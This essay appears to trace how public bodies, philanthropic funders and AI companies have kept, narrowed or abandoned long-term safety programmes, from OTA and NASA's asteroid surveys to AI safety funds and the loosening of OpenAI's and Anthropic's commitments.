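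In 1980, for example, Congress was considering a law requiring manufacturers to put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace them after a bombing. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and wouldn't work. According to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised concerns about safety and cost. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it had OTA's analysis and didn't have to rely on their claims. A few years later, the office found that lie detectors couldn't reliably tell deception from other kinds of stress, and Congress temporarily blocked a plan to use them more widely in government.

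OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, which was less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called the office very useful and nobody called it not useful. Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, quotes lawmakers who credit one OTA study with saving the Social Security Administration more than $350 million. If they are right, those savings would cover OTA's 1995 budget for about sixteen years.

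Congress closed OTA anyway after Republicans, who wanted to shrink the government, including Congress itself, took control of both houses in the 1994 elections. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but said other agencies did the same work. An older complaint was that OTA was too slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had already decided. Some Republicans had also thought the office was biased, especially after it published a study that cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield.

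The decision to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was close. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reports that the House voted 220–204 to move the office's functions to the Library of Congress, while the Senate voted 54–45 against a plan to keep them. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to end the office, although the House had set aside $15 million for the move, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Congress paid $3.6 million to close the office but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the office is still legally authorised but has no funding.

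In Lewis's data, agencies with a statute were about half as likely to close as those without one. OTA's statute gave it little protection, however, because the office needed a new appropriation every year. Congress could close the office by leaving its funding out of a spending bill that had to pass anyway.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) draws on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bimber to explain why so few people fought for the office. Its neutrality had made it few enemies, but it hadn't built a group of supporters. This fits Patashnik's account of how reforms last, since a report that recommends nothing gives nobody a victory to defend. A public body that tests AI systems would face an awkward choice, because favouring one side in its reports would gain it defenders but lose the trust that made the reports useful.

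Supporters once had to win the budget argument every year, but since 1995 opponents have only had to block the money in one house to keep the office closed. A 2003 bill would have authorised $20 million a year for a revived office and a 2007 bill $25 million, but neither left committee. By 2011 supporters were asking for $2.5 million, and the House refused. Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that the House rejected four more attempts by 2018, the last by 217 votes to 195. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million, but the final law left it out.

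The latest attempt came on 29 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes terms that seem to address the old complaints. Any member could request technical help, staff would have to reply within 14 days, and the board would try to balance the number of full studies between the parties. But FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding, so Congress could pass it and still leave the office without money.

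Some of OTA's work continued at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA lost its funding, and 15 more by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a larger team. In June 2025 a House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's budget, and Duffany reports that agency officials feared for the technology work. The committee's chairman had objected to what he called GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", at a time when GAO was investigating whether the White House was illegally withholding money. A programme inside a larger agency can thus be put at risk by a dispute unrelated to it, though in this case the final law kept GAO's budget roughly level.

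OTA's reports remained in use after the office closed. When someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, members of Congress turned to OTA's 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction.

### The committee that reviewed gene research

In 1974 scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms called for a pause in some experiments until they understood the dangers better. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and confined others to specially sealed laboratories. The accidents people feared did not happen. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments.

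The committee then took on gene therapy, in which doctors put genetic material into patients' cells. It discussed proposed trials in public before they began. In 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve or reject trials and left that decision to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the committee kept reviewing new kinds of treatment.

Two years later, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH later found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The committee had approved Gelsinger's trial in 1995, so it might not have prevented his death even with its full powers. But the episode showed that a field can look safe because researchers aren't reporting what goes wrong.

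NIH (2016) narrowed the committee's work again, on the advice of the Institute of Medicine. According to guidance from UCLA, the committee would then review a trial only if an oversight body thought the review would help significantly and the trial met one of a few criteria, such as using a new vector (the carrier that takes genetic material into cells). NIH's fact sheet *Revised Review Process for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2022) justified the change by citing decades of experience with the technology.

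In April 2019 the reviews stopped altogether. NIH would no longer register new trials, accept safety reports on existing ones or convene the committee to discuss them (NIH, 2019). It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and broadened its remit. Someone counting closures could easily miss the end of the reviews, because the agency still had a committee.

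There is a good case that the narrowing reflected learning. The committee's job was to deal with dangers nobody yet understood, and by 2019 doctors had been running gene therapy trials for almost thirty years. The FDA was already reviewing them, so researchers were reporting the same things twice. NIH said the change would bring the committee closer to its original role as an open forum on new biotechnologies. In a public comment published by NIH, a biosafety specialist who had chaired safety committees for more than 300 institutions supported the change and thought the field had advanced far enough to justify it.

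One reason to see the change as drift is that those reviews were public, whereas the FDA considers applications in confidence. After 2019 the committee no longer discussed risky new trials in the open before doctors treated the first patient. The renamed committee can discuss a whole technology, but that is a different safeguard from reviewing individual trials. NIH also had an interest in the result, since it paid for much of the research. It argued from experience, relying partly on years without disaster, but the missing reports before Gelsinger's death had shown that such a record was unreliable evidence.

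The two readings partly concern different founders. The scientists of 1974 worried mostly about dangerous organisms escaping from laboratories, and they would probably have accepted the relaxed rules if they had known how those experiments turned out. The people who later added public review of trials on patients cared about openness as well as safety, so we can't tell from safety data alone whether they would have given up that review. Relaxing the laboratory rules therefore looks like learning, but the 2019 decision is harder to judge.

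A body that tests AI systems will face similar decisions, because some tests will turn out to be unnecessary. It could make those decisions easier to judge by stating in advance what evidence would justify dropping a test, and by checking that companies have been reporting their failures.

### Counting asteroids

NASA's asteroid surveys have a target that outsiders can check. In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. Congress became more interested in the danger, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects more than 1 km across, which are large enough that one could cause a worldwide disaster. NASA met the target about three years late, announcing in 2011 that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%.

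Even this target depended on an estimate of how many such objects there were. In the early 1990s astronomers thought there might be about 2,000, and 911 would have been less than half of them. Better surveys found more objects and lowered the estimated total.

In 2005, before NASA had reached its first target, Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but did not provide the money. In 2007 NASA told Congress how it could do the survey, but said it couldn't afford to within its planned budget. By the deadline, astronomers had found only about 40% of an estimated 25,000 objects. They were finding roughly 500 a year, and at that rate would have reached 90% in about 2045.

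Spending on the programme shows that the target achieved little by itself. In 2009, four years after the law, NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year. This had grown to $40 million by 2014, according to a report that year by the agency's inspector general. But in between, two other things had happened. In 2010 President Obama proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid, so NASA needed to find suitable ones. Then in February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide, far too small to count towards either target, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people.

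The legal target mattered more for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for finding the remaining objects. Its team first proposed it in the mid-2000s, but it struggled to win on scientific merit against spacecraft that would explore other worlds, and it lost several of NASA's competitions for science missions. In 2019 NASA took it out of the competition and decided to build it as a planetary defence mission. It was an obvious way to meet the target, which NASA was about to miss.

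Funding still delayed NEO Surveyor, which NASA planned in 2021 to launch in 2026. A year later the agency asked for about $40 million for the project instead of the roughly $170 million it had planned, and put the launch back by two years. Congress provided more than NASA had asked for. NASA then committed to launching by June 2028 at a total cost of $1.2 billion, and in early 2025 it hired SpaceX for a launch no earlier than September 2027. The telescope should take about ten years to bring the total to 90%, which would be around 2037, some seventeen years after the deadline.

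The 2005 target made it hard for NASA to claim that the job was done and gave supporters a figure to cite at every budget hearing, although it neither funded the work nor kept it on schedule. The 1998 target could have had the opposite effect. If Congress had set no further goal, finding 90% of the largest objects would have been a natural point to stop.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, a large charity in Chicago, began funding work on nuclear risks in the 1980s. It supported research and campaigning outside government, including some of the work behind the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

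Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, with about $15 million of it from MacArthur. That is just under a third. The foundation's own estimate was about 45%, but of a narrower total, charitable funding for civil society groups. (A grant from the Patient Philanthropy Fund helped to pay for Toma's report.)

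In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation began concentrating on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. Its nuclear bet aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb. According to the foundation, the strategy sought a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and broad commitment among governments to a negotiated agreement on these materials by 2030.

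The consultancy ORS Impact assessed the strategy in 2019 and 2020. Its report, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), found no clear path from MacArthur's funding to the outcomes the foundation wanted. Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 had not helped. In 2021 MacArthur announced it would leave the field. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who ran the nuclear programme, attributes the decision to the midpoint review. The foundation also had a new president, who had begun re-examining its programmes.

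Critics replied that the evaluation didn't support such a large decision. The evaluators had studied the bet on bomb materials, and had said they were not judging the wider field or the grantees' work in general. MacArthur could have dropped the bet and kept funding the groups. The critics were right about the evidence, but MacArthur's trustees only had to think they could do more good elsewhere, not show that nuclear work was useless.

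A review covering about six years is also a poor test of work like this. An evaluator visiting MacArthur's early grantees in 1988 could not have known that the Soviet Union would collapse three years later and that Congress would need a plan for its weapons. But the same argument could excuse any programme that had achieved nothing so far, so a funder can't rely on it indefinitely.

Practitioners quoted by Toma also criticised the timing, calling MacArthur's exit "a big blow" at "the worst possible time". Russia invaded Ukraine less than a year after the announcement. MacArthur tried to leave carefully. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* records about $30 million in 52 final grants, which continued its funding until 2023 at roughly two-thirds of the old rate. Longview Philanthropy expected to start giving about $10 million a year, so Toma estimated the gap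 after 2023 at about $5 million, or a tenth of the field's private funding.

An individual group could lose a much larger share of its funding than that average. If MacArthur had provided 60% of one group's income and the new donor preferred other groups, that group would lose 60% of its budget while the field as a whole lost a tenth. Several organisations had few other large funders, and Toma was highly confident of a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She also thought some groups should merge or close, because donors sometimes keep an organisation going for years without giving it enough money to do its work well.

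A summary published by the MacArthur Foundation reports that many of the nuclear field's core organisations made progress on their finances during the final grants, but that the programme ended at a sensitive moment. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*, former grantees from several fields say the foundation's staff helped them through the exit and found them other funders. They also say the nuclear field has had the most acute problems of any that MacArthur left.

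### Why the asteroid surveys lasted

Of these programmes, only the asteroid surveys have kept their original purpose and grown. OTA also had a statute and relied on Congress for money every year, and congressional staff valued it highly, so legal backing, the source of funding and satisfied users cannot explain the difference.

Measurable goals do not seem to explain why the asteroid surveys lasted and MacArthur withdrew, since MacArthur's bet also came with dates. The difference may be who controlled the result. Astronomers can find more asteroids by searching harder with better telescopes, but no grantee could make governments sign an agreement on plutonium. MacArthur had a reason to leave because its goals depended on other people's decisions. An AI safety institute would be in a stronger position if it promised to test every leading model before release than if it promised an international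 treaty. However, it could test every model without making anyone safer, whereas each asteroid that astronomers find and track is one fewer that could arrive without warning.

The surveys also gained defenders as they grew. Engineers and contractors work on a $1.2 billion telescope, and their representatives in Congress have a reason to support it. By contrast, few jobs depend on a neutral report on explosives once it is written.

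It also matters whether another body is already doing the work. Officials cited overlap as a reason to end both OTA and the gene committee's reviews. The gene committee's reviews were largely duplicated, because the FDA was reviewing gene therapy trials before the committee stopped. Officials mostly just hoped that others would cover OTA's work, and GAO took seven years to publish its first comparable study. A legislature that wants to merge an AI testing body into another agency could be asked to show that the other agency has already carried out such tests.

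Four cases can't establish any of this. They differ from one another in so many ways that almost any explanation can be made to fit, and they don't show how often such programmes fail. All four are American and well known, which leaves out small programmes that closed without anyone writing about them. The asteroid surveys also had an unusual advantage, because no company loses money when NASA finds an asteroid. A body that could delay the release of a profitable AI system would have powerful opponents from the start.

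## The record of AI safety funders and independent institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, and its staff were among the first academics to write about the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Oxford shut it down in 2024, without any AI company having to oppose it. The institute still had its original purpose and had never managed to spend much of its biggest grant.

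### An institute that couldn't hire

FHI began as a three-year project. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, funded it as part of a much larger gift to Oxford, and at first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. Amlin, a reinsurance company, supplied about a fifth of the institute's income up to 2016 for work on insurers' risk models, which Sandberg considers useful but not a natural fit.

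Money stopped being the main constraint on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to about 40 staff.

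But the faculty controlled hiring and had too few administrators to do it quickly. In 2020 it also froze hiring and fundraising at FHI. As a result, a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. Staff once counted 308 emails that it took to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

The freeze did more damage because FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but an institute that relies on short contracts will soon have few people left if it can't hire. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. When FHI closed on 16 April 2024, it still had its money and its purpose, but it no longer had the authority to spend the money on that purpose.

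Oxford has said little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university told Bostrom it didn't have the capacity to manage the institute.

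FHI and the faculty had been on poor terms for years. The faculty judged work by papers in leading journals, while FHI cared more about ideas that could improve the world. FHI staff broke minor rules, such as by travelling without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who built the timing models described earlier, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with Oxford. Sandberg partly agrees, writing that staff "did not invest enough in university politics". In 2023 Oxford also suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure.

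Most of this account comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so the published story probably understates the faculty's case. The faculty's rules alone don't explain why FHI closed, because the Global Priorities Institute, which did more conventional research in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024.

FHI's closure was a failure of the institution, since nobody had changed its purpose and its work was unfinished. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, had already left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become the Centre for the Governance of AI. Senior staff discussed taking the rest of FHI out too, or moving it to an Oxford college or the physics faculty. They hesitated to leave partly because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020. Horvitz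 chose a university to host AI100 because universities last, but FHI closed even though Oxford has lasted for about nine centuries.

### An institute that changed its methods

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, nearly the opposite of its present aim. It changed direction in 2005 after one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became worried about superintelligent AI. It then spent almost two decades mainly on technical research into how to make such AI safe.

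In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time to prevent human extinction, but it saw new hope in politics because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes this hope as relative, and the goal as international agreements that would hold back the most advanced AI "for a very long time". In its communications plan, MIRI (2024) went further and set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

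This change looks like learning rather than drift. MIRI still aims to prevent extinction, as it has since 2005, and Yudkowsky has come to think that people at their present level of ability shouldn't be attempting the technical work. The 2005 change is harder to classify because it reversed MIRI's purpose. A founder led it, so it is hard to call it drift, although someone who donated in 2001 to bring AI sooner might disagree.

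MIRI's shift from technical research to policy could be a mistake even if it reflects honest learning. One person who commented on Bourgon's announcement doubted that staff hired for their technical skill could do policy work. Another expected MIRI to win little political influence while discouraging others from technical research. If making AI safe turns out to be easier than MIRI thinks, MIRI will have given up research that might have helped. Longterm Wiki quotes MIRI as saying that its main research programme had "largely failed", which is what one would expect from Ord's argument about nearsightedness for specialised work begun decades ahead.

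MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve so it can hire people and start long-term projects. At the end of 2024 it had just over two years of reserves and had held no formal fundraiser since 2019. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a year later MIRI asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of that, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year, and a matching grant provided the rest.

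MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising more money. Then the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Of the $16.3 million MIRI raised in these few months, 61% came from Moskovitz and 11% from the fundraiser's 350 donors. MIRI can now plan for several years, mainly because of Moskovitz's gift.

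FHI and MIRI have had one closure in a combined 45 years of operation. That is a closure rate of 2.2% a year, close to the average for the New Deal agencies. A rate for the field can't be estimated from these two institutes, because the sample is too small and both lasted long enough to become well known.

### Funds that closed or changed hands

Funds have been shorter-lived than the two institutes. The FTX Future Fund depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. Ough describes people from FHI and its neighbours travelling repeatedly in the summer of 2022 to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give on a huge scale. The fund was less than a year old when his exchange collapsed that November. Its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had hired people because of those promises had to find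 the money elsewhere. Organisations connected with Bankman-Fried, including FHI, also suffered from the association because he had swindled his customers.

The field had been badly exposed to this failure because more than half of the wealth in Cook and Corlouer's count was Bankman-Fried's. Donors whose wealth rises and falls together pose a milder version of the same risk. MIRI has done well when cryptocurrency prices were high, and suspects that a fall in prices in late 2025 reduced its donations.

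The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in a more orderly way in August 2026, after nine years and more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Its giving had fallen more than a year earlier, a loss that tracking closures alone would not have revealed at the time. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts LTFF's giving at $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025.

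In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one manager gives his reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and says his colleagues may not share all of them. Few others were funding AI safety in 2017, but several large programmes now fund it. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable. The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, found many of the fund's most promising grants legally risky, including some to individuals, companies and work close to politics. Over time the manager came to consider only what the host could comfortably handle. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a similar problem with its faculty, but the LTFF's managers left before theirs became a crisis.

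They didn't pass on the old fund's name to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because they thought the old fund's reputation reflected the judgement of particular people. The new fund covers pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI, though in practice the old fund had already become mostly an AI fund.

The managers divided the remaining $3.7 million between the old team's projects and the new fund. About $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of the managers had just started. Evaluators there rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who like the same project share its cost. The other $0.9 million was the new fund's first money. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer, but a commenter pointed out that in such a small field the managers would still be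 judging friends and former colleagues.

The closure is best described as succession, though the departing manager and EA Funds disagree about what the old fund had learned. The departing manager thinks people who make grants full-time rarely develop a deep understanding of the work, so he prefers evaluators who mostly do something else. The new fund has a full-time head because EA Funds credits a full-time leader with the success of its animal welfare fund. It may be possible to compare the two approaches in a few years, but neither had produced a published list of grants by 1 November 2026.

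Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund after a last round of grants in late 2026. Longview has been growing and still runs an AI fund, so this looks more like a reorganisation than a retreat. The two closures caused trouble for donors who rely on others to choose where their money goes. Giving What We Can had based its catastrophic risks fund on Longview's fund and the LTFF since 2023. It approached eight possible replacements for evaluation, and only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready in 2026. Much of what donors give to its fund from October may therefore be held until more evaluations finish in 2027.

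Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, and a non-profit called the Meridian Institute ran it. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The handover succeeded, but an association of AI companies now chooses who gets money to study AI companies' products. Manifund found no new grants from the fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down. Unless the companies put in more money, it will have worked as a short spend-down fund.

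### A growing field with one very large funder

Total giving more than tripled while these funds were closing. Manifund's estimates are in millions of dollars and are partly guesses. The 2026 column includes money that funders only expect to give.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
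| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Total funding can grow while funds close because the funds that close are small. Even in a good year, the LTFF gave an amount equal to about 1% of the 2025 total. But $5 million in small first grants serves a different purpose from $5 million added to a large institute's budget. Someone with a new idea can probably still get $20,000 at the moment, though the total doesn't show this. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. It received $25.6 million from Coefficient, so the small grants also depend partly on the largest funder.

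That is one of several overlaps in the table. Some money appears twice, once when a donor gives it to a platform and again when the platform passes it on. This hardly affects the shares. Leaving out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund would raise Coefficient's 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

The $1 billion is a bigger problem, because Coefficient is allocating it to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If three-quarters went to AI, its share would be 47%. The 2025 figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it includes $85 million from a fund with a wider remit. Without that money, the share would be 67%.

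Coefficient's share could also be higher, because the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. If the foundation gave nothing in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The table supports the claim that one funder provides roughly half or more of the money, but it is weaker evidence that this funder's share is falling.

Separate funds can also share a donor. Coefficient gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has also joined the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, the original donor, in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund grew by $29 million in 2026, and its main round included $29 million from Moskovitz. He has also backed Lightcone Commons, in addition to his gift to MIRI. An institute with grants from all of these sources could lose most of its income if Moskovitz stopped giving, even though it appears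 to have several supporters.

### Two large funders or one

The main reason for new donors to create a second funder as large as Coefficient, rather than double Coefficient's size, is that an institute could then survive a rejection from either one. When one organisation provides most of the money, a single programme officer can decide whether a grantee survives, and institutes may plan their research around what that officer will like.

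A second funder can also support good projects that the first wrongly rejected. Suppose two funders each wrongly reject 30% of good projects and wrongly accept 5% of harmful ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 90 good proposals and 10 harmful ones, one funder would support, on average, 63 good projects and half a harmful one. Between them, the two would support about 82 good projects and one harmful one.

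The extra harmful project is the best argument for a single funder. If any funder can support a project alone, a dangerous project has to persuade only one of them. Researchers at FHI helped to identify this problem and named it the unilateralist's curse. With these numbers, a second funder is still worthwhile unless a harmful project does about 40 times as much damage as a good one does good. That seems unlikely for most research, but it is quite possible for work that might speed up dangerous AI.

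Funders could reduce this risk by sharing their assessments before they decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on grants that might do harm. But the more funders consult each other, the less independent their judgements become.

A new funder would probably make worse decisions at first, and it might hire staff away from the existing one. But it would make the field less likely to lose all its large funders. If each funder has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, a field with one has a 46% chance of losing it within twenty years. With two, the chance of losing at least one rises to 70%, but the chance of losing both is only 21%. For programmes that have to last for decades, reducing the chance of losing both matters more. The nuclear field survived MacArthur's withdrawal partly because MacArthur had supplied only about a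 third of its private funding.

The 21% figure holds only if the two funders' fortunes are independent. Much of the new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies, and they might all lose it in the same crash. They could also be reluctant to fund work that threatens those companies. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that no financial interest affects its policy grants. A second large funder would therefore add the most if its money came from outside the AI industry.

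### How far ahead the money goes

Few funders have publicly promised funding beyond the next two or three years. Coefficient is funding BlueDot for three years and giving Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, more than $70 million over two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grantees once a year. Lightcone Commons hopes to hold a funding round every month, which would help applicants who need a quick answer but would not guarantee them funding for longer.

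The clearest exception is the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. That is roughly $10 million a year, or about 0.5% of what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA has also promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. Funders may have made other long commitments in private. Coefficient's donors are rich enough to keep giving for a long time if they want to, but a grantee can't hire people based on the possibility that they will.

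Funders don't always keep public promises either. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived and the promise is no longer on the foundation's website.

Funders have good reasons to make short commitments. A funder who expects transformative AI by 2030 has little reason to make a ten-year grant, and one who renews every two years can learn from the results. But Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term, less restricted funding is worth more than a large sum, because researchers need stability to work on a subject before it becomes fashionable. Short commitments also do the most harm to the activities that take longest. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027, for example, will finish after most of the field's public commitments have expired. The Future of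 Life Institute, a charity that works on AI risk, has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses the programme.

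## The record of company and government commitments on AI

AI companies and governments can spend far more on safety than charities can, and governments can write their promises into law. Both have made public commitments since 2023, but companies have already abandoned or rewritten some of theirs, and governments have postponed or dropped some too.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the problem in four years. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at safety research as a person, then run it on a huge scale. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

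Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this promise, and it was unclear what would count as keeping it. One person familiar with the team said its members never learned whether they would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

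Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more. Most of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever never went back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

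Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024) and told reporters that this had begun weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach that relied more on testing models under development.

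In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour the 20% promise, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI replied that it did and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI had set the computing power aside for controlling superintelligent AI, and the later wording could also cover work on making current products safer.

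The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has not broken the promise, but that does little to help researchers who needed the chips in 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable AI. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

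In its policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable faster than it could add the safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Anthropic enforced the policy itself. After a year it reported several lapses, which it thought had posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

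Anthropic also loosened some of the rules. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter limit had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided they did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

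Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

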